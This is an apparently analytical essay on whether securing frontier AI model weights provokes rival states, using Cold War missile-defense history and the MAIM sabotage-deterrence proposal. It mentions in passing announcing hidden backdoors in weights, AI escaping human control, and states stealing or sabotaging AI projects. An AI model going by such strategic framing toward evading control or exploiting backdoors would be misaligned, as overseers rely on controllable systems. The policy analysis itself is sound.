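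In the late 1990s, North Korea became the threat used to justify an American missile defense, as China had been thirty years earlier. It launched a rocket over Japan in August 1998, and the following year Congress made it national policy to deploy a defense against limited missile attack as soon as the technology allowed. The Clinton administration planned to put 100 interceptors in Alaska, which would have done very little against Russia's thousands of warheads. But a defense sized for North Korea was also about the right size for China, which had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland. If defenders fire four interceptors at each incoming warhead, 100 interceptors can engage 25 warheads, which is more than China could have launched even before absorbing a first strike.

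The United States began installing interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004 and eventually had 44. For most of the next two decades, U.S. officials said the system was not intended for Russia or China and could not stop their arsenals, but both governments continued to object. In January 2025, President Trump ordered work on a much larger defense, later named Golden Dome, against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries." Anyone in Moscow or Beijing who had argued that the limited system was only a beginning could now claim to have been right.

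Both cases show a gap in the Bayesian argument. Bayes' rule helps B estimate A's intentions, but B also has to consider what it would lose if the estimate is wrong or A's government changes. Missile defense could take away most of B's ability to retaliate, which is alarming even if there is only a 5% chance that A is hostile. Better weight security sets B back a few months, so a 5% chance of hostility matters much less. The commercial motive therefore reassures B mainly because B has little to lose. If A's lead could cancel B's deterrent within months, B would worry about A's weight security no matter how many criminals it also kept out.

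There is also a parallel to China's position in 2000. Security measures work against both criminals and spies, just as interceptors work against warheads regardless of who launched them. Security built to defeat a crime syndicate would also defeat the intelligence service of a small or middling state, while the strongest services would still have a good chance of getting in. Countries whose hackers are about as good as the best criminals would lose most from SL3, although nobody designed it with them in mind.

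### The line drawn in 1997

If rivals object only to the highest levels of security, governments might agree on a threshold below which security measures are acceptable. The United States and Russia tried something similar with missile defense.

The ABM Treaty restricted defenses against long-range, or strategic, missiles. It allowed theater defenses, which protect troops and allies against shorter-range missiles, but prohibited giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles or testing them for that purpose. It did not define the boundary between the two kinds of missile. Iraq's Scud attacks during the 1991 Gulf War increased American interest in better theater defenses, and from late 1993 the United States and Russia negotiated over the boundary.

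In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two statements that used speed and range to separate theater missile defenses from strategic ones. The first covered interceptors that fly no faster than 3 kilometers per second. Countries could deploy these as long as they never tested them against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometers per second or had a range above 3,500 kilometers. Warheads from intercontinental missiles travel at roughly 7 kilometers per second, so the target speed limit left a margin.

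The second statement covered faster interceptors, which were more likely to be useful against strategic missiles. It set the same limits on test targets and banned interceptors based in space, but it did not declare the faster systems lawful and left each country to judge whether its own complied with the treaty. The agreement was therefore clearer about the slower interceptors, which worried Russia less.

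The boundary never took effect. Many Republicans in the Senate wanted to end the ABM Treaty, and Clinton did not submit the agreements for approval. The Russian parliament approved them in 2000, but on the condition that START II, a treaty that would have cut both countries' long-range weapons, would take effect only if the United States approved them too. The boundary lost its purpose when the United States left the ABM Treaty, and Russia announced the next day that it was no longer bound by START II.

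The agreements are weak evidence about whether such a line can hold, because American politics killed them before the line could be tested. Technology would have strained it anyway. In November 2020 the US Navy used the SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor that the United States and Japan had developed against shorter-range missiles, to destroy a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile.

A similar line in AI would most obviously fall between SL3 and SL4, so that companies could defend against criminals but not against the routine work of foreign intelligence agencies. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to stop short of security that would keep out a superpower. But the 1997 line was easier to verify than this one would be, because the negotiators defined it by test targets and each side had ways to observe the other's missile tests. Companies test their security in private and have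 good reason to keep the results secret, since thieves could use them. Anthropic withholds parts of its public roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its protections.

A list of security measures wouldn't show which attackers a company is preparing for, either. Google says its levels follow the goals of RAND's scale, not the specific measures RAND lists under each level. Its SL2+, though intended to defend against non-state attackers, may include exercises that simulate "advanced persistent threats," the patient and well-funded hacking groups that often work for governments. An outsider who learned of such an exercise could easily conclude that the company was preparing for state attackers.

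Rivals might find it easier to monitor a cruder agreement that left companies alone but covered sealed sites run or paid for by governments. Satellites can photograph guarded perimeters, and government money and cleared staff are hard to hide completely. Such an agreement would also follow the distinction that most affected the result in the Bayes example. It would still not cover a company that quietly reached SL4 in an ordinary-looking building.

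### Terrorists, rivals and the reasons people give

Governments that distrust each other still share an interest in keeping some models away from terrorists. If a model could help a small group create a dangerous pathogen, an outbreak could reach B's cities as easily as A's. So B may prefer that A's weights be secure, even if it would like its own spies to be able to steal them. This shared interest has no real counterpart in missile defense, because the Soviet Union gained nothing when American cities became harder to hit.

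Developers' policies allow for this common interest. Anthropic recommends that the industry set its required level of security by the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers under such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. In principle, a rival could therefore help reduce the security aimed at it by accepting the same rules. But no such regime exists between the United States and China, and each would need to be very confident that the other was complying before it reduced its security.

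B's interest in stopping terrorists also gives it a reason to want A's weights secured only up to about SL3. Terrorist groups rarely have the hacking ability of a good crime syndicate, so SL3 should stop nearly all of them. Above SL3, better security at A's company makes B little safer and further reduces B's own chance of stealing the weights. The one exception is that a poorly secured state might steal a dangerous model and then lose it to someone else. SL4 at A's company would protect B from that, too.

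Some of the strongest advocates of security give a reason that B would find much less comforting. Aschenbrenner argues mainly that the United States has a lead in the race to superintelligence and will hand it to the Chinese Communist Party unless it protects its secrets. He also mentions terrorists, rogue states and the need to contain AI systems that escape human control. He wants datacenters with no outside connections and physical security to match the most secure military bases, and he thinks this will require the government. He also says that a lead of one or two years would give the United States time to make AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would force it to rush. Readers in Beijing would probably pay more attention to the American lead than to his plan to use it for safety.

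The developers' own documents contain milder versions. In the roadmap that lists its security goals, Anthropic says it wants policies that make AI safe without slowing "the AI development of democracies relative to that of autocracies."

Such statements can undo some of the benefit of a commercial motive. Using the earlier illustrative numbers, if prominent calls to secure AI to stay ahead of B are twice as likely in a country whose government seeks dominance, hearing them after seeing only ordinary security raises B's estimate from 0.31 to about 0.48. This probably overstates the effect. Aschenbrenner does not speak for the US government, and in a country with a free press somebody will make nearly every argument, whatever the government wants. B's analysts ought to give more weight to what officials say and fund.

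Still, advocates' incentives make the problem worse at the highest security levels. Thieves and terrorists are reason enough to reach SL3, but anyone who wants a government to pay for SL5 has to name an attacker who could defeat any lower level, and China is the obvious candidate. McNamara could describe Sentinel as a defense against a country weaker than the Soviet Union, but people who campaign for state-proof weight security have no weaker country to name.

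## Which nuclear protections were thought safe, and which of them does weight security resemble?

Premise 4 compares weight security with missile defense for a country's cities. Cold War strategists feared that kind of protection, but many wanted both sides to protect their missiles better and to lock their warheads against thieves and rogue officers. If weight security is more like those measures, the premise is much weaker.

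### Weapons and cities

In 1958 Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, attacked the common belief that nuclear war had become very unlikely simply because both sides had thermonuclear weapons. His paper, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, called the balance precarious and deterrence "the product of sustained intelligent effort." Narang and Sagan, in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, call it arguably the most influential paper on nuclear strategy of the Cold War. Bombers parked on a few known airfields tempt an enemy to strike first, because the strike may destroy them all. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* discusses ways to remove that temptation: hardened sites for Atlas missiles, land-mobile Minuteman missiles, barges, more use of the Polaris submarine idea, and aircraft that could keep missiles aloft for three to five days at a time.

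The economist Thomas Schelling showed why numbers and protection both matter. In an example from *The strategy of conflict* (1980; first edition 1960), a country needs 100 missiles to survive a first strike, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire about 200 to get it down to 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs 800, and if it has 800, the attacker needs 2,400. A treaty that allowed more missiles could therefore be safer than one that allowed fewer, contrary to the usual case for disarmament.

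Hardened silos have a similar effect. If concrete and steel cut the chance that each shot destroys a missile from one in two to one in four, reducing 200 missiles to 100 takes about 490 shots instead of 200. The attacker uses far more missiles than it destroys, so striking first stops being worthwhile.

*Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) describes the change in thinking about arms control that followed. The new approach aimed to make retaliatory forces more secure, less prone to accidents and less dependent on striking quickly to survive. Schelling compared a standoff between two such forces to an exchange of hostages, in which each side's cities are the hostages and restrain that side only while they remain exposed. By this reasoning, protecting weapons stabilizes deterrence and protecting cities destabilizes it.

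The rule makes sense because the two protections are useful at different times. A silo protects a missile only until launch, so country A's silos help it if country B attacks first, but not after A has fired the missiles in them. A's cities still need protection after A attacks, and a shield over them works best then. Herbert York, a former head of research at the Pentagon, combined the two concerns in *Dr. York's statement to Armed Services Committee* (1971). He considered a deterrent credible if enough of it would survive a surprise attack and then get past the attacker's defenses. A's silos help its missiles survive, but B's missile defense makes them less likely to reach their targets.

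The rule has limits. Schelling wanted the protected weapons to be able to hurt the enemy's population but not to attack its strategic forces. B would find a silo much less reassuring if the missile inside were accurate enough to destroy B's own silos.

It also applies only where peace depends on hostages. In a passage quoted on the blog Isegoria, Schelling imagines a hundred miles of rough water separating each of the powers of 1914 from its most worrisome enemy. The technology of the time would then have favored the country being invaded. The water would have protected cities as well as armies, but this would have been harmless, since nobody in 1914 was keeping the peace by threatening to destroy cities.

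Not everyone accepted the rule even for nuclear weapons. NIPP's *From the Archive* (2023) reprints a proposal called "Arms Control Through Defense," in which each side has 100 missiles and elaborate defenses. If one side secretly built another 100, the other would not worry much, because its defenses might cope with 200 almost as well. Neither side would trust its own defenses enough to start a war, and both would be safer from smaller nuclear powers. The proposal suggests that the rule depends on circumstances, but it doesn't refute the rule for the Cold War, because it assumes arsenals far smaller than the real ones.

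### Safeguard

President Nixon used the rule when he replaced Sentinel with Safeguard. In the White House's *Press Conference No. 4* (1969), he said that even a heavy defense of American cities would leave 30 to 40 million people dead, and that it would be "more provocative" because it would make an American first strike credible. He said a defense of missile fields "need not be perfect," since it only had to save enough missiles to make the Soviet Union hesitate to attack. He planned to start by defending two Minuteman missile fields.

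He had tested this reasoning on his advisers that month. According to the notes in *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXIV*, he asked why the United States shouldn't just build more offensive missiles. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, answered that this would be more provocative. Vice President Agnew asked what good the system did if the Soviet Union could still damage American cities. Packard replied that the country had no way to limit such damage and depended on its ability to retaliate.

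Safeguard is an imperfect example, though, because only one of the three aims the Department of Defense listed for it was to protect retaliatory forces from a Soviet attack. The others were to defend the American people against China and to stop accidental launches from anywhere. The National Security Archive judges that Safeguard's missions were essentially the same as Sentinel's. A thin defense of the whole country protects cities a little, however the president describes it. Senator Edmund Muskie warned in the Congressional Record for 1969 that the Soviet Union might respond as if the system worked perfectly.

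The ABM Treaty's low limits removed most of the ambiguity. The United States used its allowance to defend a missile field in North Dakota. The site became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down. A rule based only on what a defense protected would have forbidden the other permitted site, around the capital, but 100 interceptors could not have saved Moscow from a full American attack. So the negotiators relied on the size of a defense at least as much as on what it protected.

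### Locks and guards

Some nuclear protections have nothing to do with surviving an attack. Their purpose is to prevent the wrong person from using a weapon.

By 1960 the United States kept many warheads at allied bases in Europe, some on allied aircraft guarded by little more than an American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for these weapons. Nobody could arm a locked warhead without a code that its guards did not normally hold, and later versions disabled the weapon after several wrong guesses. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would copy them, because locks on Soviet warheads would reduce the risk of an unauthorized launch against Americans without protecting Soviet cities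 from retaliation. Describing the locks also carried little risk, because a rival who learned how they worked still could not open one without the code.

The United States later went further and paid for its former enemy's security. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were in four new countries, and some of its enriched uranium was in badly guarded buildings. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on the problem in the first year. The money paid for safer railcars and containers for warheads, helped build a storage plant for weapons material, and paid crews to cut up missiles and submarines. The cooperation depended on good relations. Russia let the original agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining work on nuclear security after it annexed Crimea. McNaughton's speech is therefore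 better evidence than this program that rivals can want each other's weapons to be secure, although he asked far less of the Soviet Union.

### Weights as warheads in storage

When the worry is theft by terrorists, weight security resembles these locks and guards. A's measures keep a dangerous tool from people B also fears, without making B's missiles less effective.

Encryption works somewhat like a coded lock, because a stolen file is useless without the key. But the chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a thief who reaches them at that point gets a working copy. An encrypted file also can't disable itself after several wrong guesses, since the thief can keep a spare and start again, so the protection depends entirely on the key. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies also deter theft by announcing that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, which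 could expose anyone who ran a stolen model to attack. A thief would struggle to find out whether the announcement was a bluff.

The comparison fails most seriously because a thief can copy a model's weights without removing them. The owner of a stolen warhead can discover the loss by counting, knows how many weapons to look for and may recover them, and the thief can use each one only once. Counting doesn't reveal that a model has been copied, and the thief can run it indefinitely and give copies to anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if the weights become public, the spread is irreversible.

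Late protection therefore helps much less with weights than with uranium. American money could help in the 1990s despite years of poor security, because most of the material was still there to lock up. Better security at an AI company does nothing about a model that someone has already copied. Hendrycks and colleagues invoke Nunn–Lugar when they propose urging China to safeguard its AI chips. The precedent fits chips better than weights, because smuggling a chip removes it from where it was kept.

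A government that taught a rival to guard its weights well would also be shutting out its own spies. It might still share methods that stop criminals, but it would have a reason to keep the best ones to itself. The United States, by contrast, lost nothing when Soviet warheads got locks, because it wasn't planning to steal the warheads.

### Weights as missiles in silos

A model might also be a weapon that has to survive an attack. A might use one to defend its military networks, or to help its commanders communicate after a nuclear strike. Protecting that model would help preserve A's ability to retaliate, so B should not object under the Cold War rule.

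But copying a model doesn't destroy it. A silo saves a missile from an attack that would leave A with fewer missiles, whereas A is just as well armed after B steals the weights. The two aims can even conflict. The easiest way to make a file survive is to keep copies in many places, but Nevo and colleagues, in their RAND report, recommend keeping all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of destroying the copy at any one site, a thief has a 5% chance of succeeding at any one site, and the outcomes are independent:

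| Sites holding a copy | Chance that at least one copy survives | Chance that someone steals the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |

Spreading missiles across many silos gives thieves more targets, but breaking into one silo gets them only one weapon, whereas stealing a single copy of a model's weights gets them the whole model. A copy that survives an attack is also useless without chips to run it, so the closest equivalent of a silo would be a datacenter built to withstand attack.

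Secrecy is a better parallel. A submarine survives because the enemy can't find it. If B had a copy of the model that defends A's networks, it could search it privately for inputs that make the model fail, then use them all at once in a war. Keeping the weights secret would therefore protect A's forces much as hiding a submarine does.

Even so, B has more reason to worry about a secured model than about a submarine. Protecting a model helps an owner who attacks first, because the model keeps working throughout the attack, whereas a missile is used up once it is launched. Schelling's condition about the kind of weapon also applies. If A's model were good at locating B's submarines, it would be a first-strike weapon, and protecting it would not make the situation more stable. B can therefore take reassurance from the silo comparison only for models that help A survive or retaliate.

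### Weights as cities

Cities were hostages in the Cold War because their exposure to attack helped deter each side. A's model is also a hostage if the threat to destroy it is what keeps A from using AI to dominate B. In that case, protecting the model could free A from restraint, and weight security might resemble a shield over cities. If the threat isn't what restrains A, the resemblance is as weak as it would have been in 1914, when nobody's safety depended on leaving cities exposed.

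The parallel also requires security to prevent damage, because B can harm a hostage only by damaging it. Security that stops only copying leaves the hostage as exposed as before.

In one unusual case, B could use theft as a threat by stealing A's weights in advance and warning that it will publish them if A tries to dominate it. Publication would wreck the model's commercial value and end A's exclusive use of it, so weight security would deprive B of a real means of punishment. But publication would also give the model to terrorists and all of B's other rivals. The more dangerous the model, the more B would hurt itself by publishing it, so A might well not believe the threat.

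Hendrycks and colleagues describe a different threat. In MAIM, rivals threaten to disable the whole AI project, including its chips, power supply and training runs as well as its weights.

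## Do threats to sabotage AI projects restore the comparison?

Threats to sabotage AI projects restore much of the comparison for measures that protect a project against sabotage, but much less of it for weight security. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, compare fortified datacenters with missile defense. Their advice on model weights is different and comes from another part of the same paper.

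### Why a bid for dominance would invite sabotage

The argument starts with the risks to country B as country A nears superintelligence. If A keeps control of the system, it may be able to do what it likes to B. If A loses control, the system may endanger everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a summary from the organization that Hendrycks directs, concludes that rivals would probably threaten or carry out preventive sabotage because both outcomes are bad for them.

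Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no rival could trust a promise by A to use its AI peacefully. They think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. A lead of a few months may stay that size until a recursion begins, but the leader's research could then speed up so much that nobody else catches up. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave B time to respond.

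*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues, as Mueller does, that B might act on this fear even if AI can't deliver dominance. Private ownership may not reassure B much. The paper cites research that found Chinese military researchers consistently linked American state power to the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company that built the Go-playing system AlphaGo.

B must also be able to disrupt the project. Hendrycks and Khoja believe strong states already can. Frontier datacenters are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat, most developers have lax security, and the supply chains for the best AI chips are fragile.

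Hendrycks and colleagues arrange B's options on an escalation ladder that runs from spying and covert sabotage, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on datacenters, to hostilities that reach beyond AI. B would presumably start with a mild step, because it may persuade A to stop before B has to consider a harsher one. If A expects all this, it may never make the attempt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers both a case in which states sabotage each other's projects and one in which the threat alone leads them to police themselves. It adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see the other's work and sabotage it.

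Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because states don't need a treaty to create it. In their view, spying and sabotage are easy enough that anyone who bids for dominance must expect them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates this prediction from the recommendation that states should try to make MAIM work. He divides the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

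- He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months.
- If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a scenario can be unlikely overall even when each step is more likely than not.

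The evidence that AI projects are vulnerable is stronger than the evidence that anyone is deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves report that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, which is the activity MAIM is supposed to discourage. A commenter on the Center for AI Safety newsletter wondered whether the apparent lack of sabotage so far meant that rivals were counting on espionage instead. Still, if the threat of sabotage restrains A, now or in the future, B has a reason to care how well A protects its project.

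### Fortified datacenters and stolen weights

Hendrycks and colleagues draw the comparison with missile defense when they explain how to keep MAIM stable. By analogy with the ABM Treaty, they recommend that states reach understandings not to fortify their datacenters. This advice is about keeping AI projects open to attack, not about letting rivals copy the weights.

Their advice on information security belongs to a separate plan for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. They propose protecting weights from terrorists and from insiders who might leak or steal them. They don't propose keeping out the strongest states, which they consider implausible, and they say that trying would raise the risk of escalation.

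Delaney recommends that people who favor MAIM not pursue SL5, because weaker security would let states see more of each other's AI projects and would make cyberattacks on those projects more effective. B would then have less need for missiles. Both reasons concern observation and sabotage rather than theft, so they would count against weight security only to the extent that the measures protecting the weights also blocked observation or sabotage.

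Hendrycks and colleagues do mention stolen weights among the covert measures on their escalation ladder. This is a little odd, because theft alone disables nothing. Theft might belong there because it also lets B keep A from getting too far ahead, by catching up. But a regime in which everyone could do that would rest on copying rivals' models rather than on the threat of making them malfunction.

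In their account of MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues compare missile defense only to fortified datacenters, not to weight security.

In their later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects against sabotage in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. They say that if a state rejects demands for transparency and negotiation, and keeps hardening its projects after others have begun to sabotage them, this would be "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions." The refusal to negotiate might be good evidence of that, but the hardening is much weaker evidence, because almost any state would try to protect its datacenters once they were attacked. By the Bayesian reasoning used earlier for sealed sites, B should not change its mind because of something that peaceful and aggressive states are equally likely to do.

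### The AI project as a hostage

MAIM revives the comparison because B deters A from bidding for dominance by threatening to disable A's AI project, as Cold War rivals deterred each other by threatening cities. If A makes the project impossible to disable, B loses its means of deterring A.

Some invented numbers show how this might look to A. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to A, and that a failed bid costs it 60 in wasted investment and damaged relations. If B's sabotage works 70% of the time, a bid is worth:

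0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12

A is better off not trying. If A hardens the project so that sabotage works only 20% of the time, the same bid is worth:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68

So B has good reason to care about concrete and backup power, even though neither can hurt anyone. B is in much the same position as Germany's eastern neighbors in Jervis's example of the fortified border.

Weight security also affects this calculation, but only by changing how much dominance is worth to A. If B can steal the finished model, A's dominance is less complete and might be worth only 60, which makes the value of a bid −24. Securing the weights raises the bid's value to −12, which is still a loss. With these numbers, including a 70% chance of sabotage, the bid is worthwhile only if dominance is worth more than 140.

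The hostage comparison depends on the premise that sabotage keeps the peace. Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, does not accept that premise. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to get away with attacking it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, his colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also argue for making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. On this view, a hardened datacenter is closer to a missile in a silo than to a city under a shield, so the Cold War rule about weapons and cities would favor protecting it. Which view is right depends largely on whether threats of sabotage would deter anyone.

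### Punishment and prevention

Even if MAIM works as its supporters hope, it differs from nuclear deterrence in when B carries out its threat. In nuclear deterrence, B retaliates after A has attacked, when B knows what A has done and can still respond if some of B's missiles have survived. Under MAIM, B has to sabotage A's project before A's AI gives it dominance, because afterward B may have no way to punish A. B must therefore act while it is still unsure what A is building or what A would do with it.

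AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* draws the same distinction, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program and complain that critics judge it by the standards of retaliation. A threat to retaliate works poorly if the victim can't tell who attacked. MAIM doesn't have this problem, since the prospect of losing its project may deter A even if A would never learn who was responsible. Mazarr is more critical of MAIM, which he says "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War balance. In his account, the peace rested on each side's secure ability to strike second, and a constant threat to act first would have undermined it.

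The difference matters for protection because hardening takes time. A has to plan, build and test its defenses, and B may be able to watch some of this. If it does, B knows that sabotage will be harder next year than it is now.

An unfinished missile shield also gives a rival a deadline, since its missiles will be worth less once the shield works. But the Soviet Union couldn't attack before a shield was finished, because the United States could retaliate throughout. Sabotaging a datacenter is dangerous, but much less so than starting a nuclear war, so B might do it before hardening removes the opportunity. In this respect, hardening under MAIM could be more provocative than missile defense was.

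### A closing window

Another example, also with invented numbers, shows when B would hurry. B thinks there is a 40% chance that A's project is threatening. If the project is threatening and succeeds, B loses 100. If B attempts sabotage, it loses 20, which includes the risk that A retaliates. An attempt now has a 70% chance of working. B can act now or wait until it learns whether the project is threatening.

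If B acts now, it pays 20 whatever the truth is. It also loses 100 if the project is threatening and the sabotage fails:

20 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 32

If B waits, and sabotage will still work 70% of the time, it pays only if the project turns out to be threatening:

0.4 × (20 + 0.3 × 100) = 20

B is better off waiting, because 60% of the time it will find that the project is harmless and save itself the 20.

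Now suppose that A starts to harden the project, and that by the time B learns the truth sabotage will work only 20% of the time:

0.4 × (20 + 0.8 × 100) = 40

Acting now gives B the smaller expected loss, 32, even though B still thinks the project is probably harmless. B waits if it expects later sabotage to work more than 40% of the time, and attacks now if it expects a lower chance. A has therefore provoked the attack it feared, though it may have wanted only to protect itself.

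The danger of an attack is greatest during construction. If A finished the work before B noticed, B would have lost the chance to attack before the hardening was complete. Its expected loss would be 40 instead of 20, and it might look for another way to restrain A. Hardening in secret could therefore be less likely to provoke an immediate attack than hardening openly, although a rival that discovered the work halfway through would probably assume the worst.

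Hardening can have this effect even if it doesn't stop every kind of attack. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which it calls a "dangerously unstable situation." One of its examples is a state that fires at a datacenter because it wrongly believes that its opponent is training the most advanced AI system there. In the timing example, suppose hardening blocks the quieter methods but leaves missiles with a 70% chance of success. If launching a missile strike would lower B's payoff by more than 50, B does better to use quiet sabotage now than to wait and possibly need missiles later, so it might attack early partly to avoid a more dangerous attack later.

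B's decision also depends heavily on how suspicious it is. If B puts the probability that the project is threatening at 0.6, it would act early if it expected the success rate of sabotage to fall below about 57%, so even modest hardening could prompt it to act. At a probability of 0.2, B's expected loss is 26 if it acts now but only 20 if it does nothing, so it would leave the project alone however much A hardened it.

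A might therefore make hardening safer by making itself less threatening to B. Patell and Guest list three claims a rival may doubt: that AI can make dominance possible, that the United States is on track to achieve it, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If B gave these claims probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the chance that all three were true would be about 0.39. Halving the last probability would reduce that chance to about 0.20, low enough to remove B's reason to attack early.

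Halving it would be difficult. Patell and Guest explain that penalties for breaking a promise may look trivial compared with what a country could gain from dominance, and that the next government may not share the intentions of the one that made the promise. One of their suggestions is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. But a promise of restraint does not reassure a rival that mainly fears A will lose control of its AI.

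### What theft protection changes

Measures that only prevent copying do not change the 70%. B can disable the project next year as easily as it can today, so it still loses 20 by waiting and 32 by acting now. They therefore give B no reason to sabotage the project early.

If anything, expecting A to secure its weights next year gives B a reason to steal them this year. That is bad for A, but a rushed theft is much less likely to start a war than a rushed attack on a datacenter.

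Hendrycks and Khoja seem to contradict this when they warn that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war "if they lose hope of disrupting rivals' development or stealing their best models." Their warning suggests that preventing theft could be as dangerous as preventing sabotage. Delaney similarly thinks that a laggard that can keep stealing models may never need sabotage.

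They have a point, because the example so far has assumed that B can't steal the model. Suppose instead that B can, and that stealing it would reduce B's loss from 100 to 60 because B would be less far behind. The table gives B's expected costs with and without each kind of protection, assuming that B does nothing whenever sabotage would cost more than it saved.

| What A has protected | Cost to B of acting now | Cost to B of waiting |
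|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.2 | 15.2 |
| Weights only | 32 | 20 |
| Datacenter only | 27.2 | 24 |
| Both | 32 | 40 |

Securing the weights makes B worse off by the same amount whether it acts or waits, so waiting is still better for B by 12. This is true however much theft was worth to B. As long as sabotage will work as well later as it does now, acting early only commits B to sabotage that it may turn out not to need.

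Weight security can still make an early attack more likely when combined with hardening. With these numbers, B tolerates a hardened datacenter if it can still steal the weights, but attacks early if A secures the weights too. Hardening alone could provoke an early attack if B were more suspicious. At a probability of 0.6, for example, B would attack while A was hardening the datacenter, even if B could still steal the weights.

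Protecting the weights from theft could also eventually give B a reason to sabotage the project. Once B knows that the project is a threat, an attack that loses B 20 points and works 70% of the time is worthwhile only if B would otherwise lose more than about 29. If stealing the model could bring B's loss below that, B would rather steal than attack, but it could no longer steal once A secured the weights. Hendrycks and Khoja's warning therefore still holds in part, because a rival that can no longer steal may be more willing to attack. But B would have no reason to attack before it knew that the project was a threat, unless something else, such as hardening or A's growing military power, was about to make attacking harder.

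Theft also remains useful after sabotage has lost its purpose. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Separately, it recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. It argues that a country with AGI would still have to put it to use before gaining wealth or military power. If so, a lagging state can wait until its rival has succeeded and then try to catch up, whereas a state that relies on sabotage must decide earlier and with less information.

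These results assume that A can secure its weights without making the project harder to sabotage or observe. If those measures cut sabotage's chance of success below 40%, B would have as much reason to attack early as if A had deliberately hardened its datacenter.

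## Would threats of sabotage deter, and what follows for hardening if they would not?

The calculations about hardening assumed that B's sabotage would work 70% of the time and that A would take the threat seriously. Critics of MAIM doubt both assumptions. If they are right, B may lose much less from a fortified datacenter than from a missile shield, but that depends on why the threat fails. If sabotage doesn't work, B loses little when A hardens its project. If sabotage would work but the threat of it doesn't deter A, sabotage may still be B's last means of stopping the project, and losing it would be serious.

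Two essays make many of the objections. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective, such as a clear trigger, visible missiles and a force that survives a first strike. They don't think sabotage of AI projects clearly has any of them. *Refining MAIM* is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, but gives only its author's views. It applies a checklist from general work on deterrence. To deter A, B needs a line that A must cross to do the forbidden thing, a way to see A cross it, a credible threat, and a penalty larger than A's gain.

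### The missing line

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI projects advance in small steps, each of which may seem too small to fight over. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does draw a line at the start of an intelligence recursion.

The MIRI essay says this line is far too late, because some people think a recursion could run too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Drawing the line earlier, at models that could carry out a recursion, is also difficult. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, and developers can improve a model after training in ways they did not foresee.

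Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would have time to interrupt a recursion, and that a line need not be precise to deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This example supports MAIM less than it seems to, because everyone would know if the grid went down, and the only doubt is how the United States would respond. With AI, B may not know whether A has crossed the line.

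Inspections would reduce that doubt, and supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. The MIRI essay points out that this is circular, because B needs inspections to see a breach and can't threaten to punish one it can't see. The essay favors drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily, though this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

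Hardening is more dangerous when the line is vague, because B can see excavation and concrete more easily than what AI systems are doing inside a building, and may treat the construction itself as the line. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, who defends MAIM, suggests that a state could threaten to attack any attempt to build a large underground datacenter. That rule would be fairly clear, but it would penalize A for a precaution that a peaceful government might take, and it would not cover a recursion running in an ordinary building.

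### Delay instead of defeat

A state can deter by denial, convincing its rival that an attempt will fail, or by punishment, threatening to make even a successful attempt too costly. Sabotaging an AI project is mainly denial, so its power to deter depends on how reliably it works. Critics give several reasons to expect that it would only slow a project down:

- Developers track a model's performance closely during training. The MIRI essay expects them to notice interference and return to an earlier saved version.
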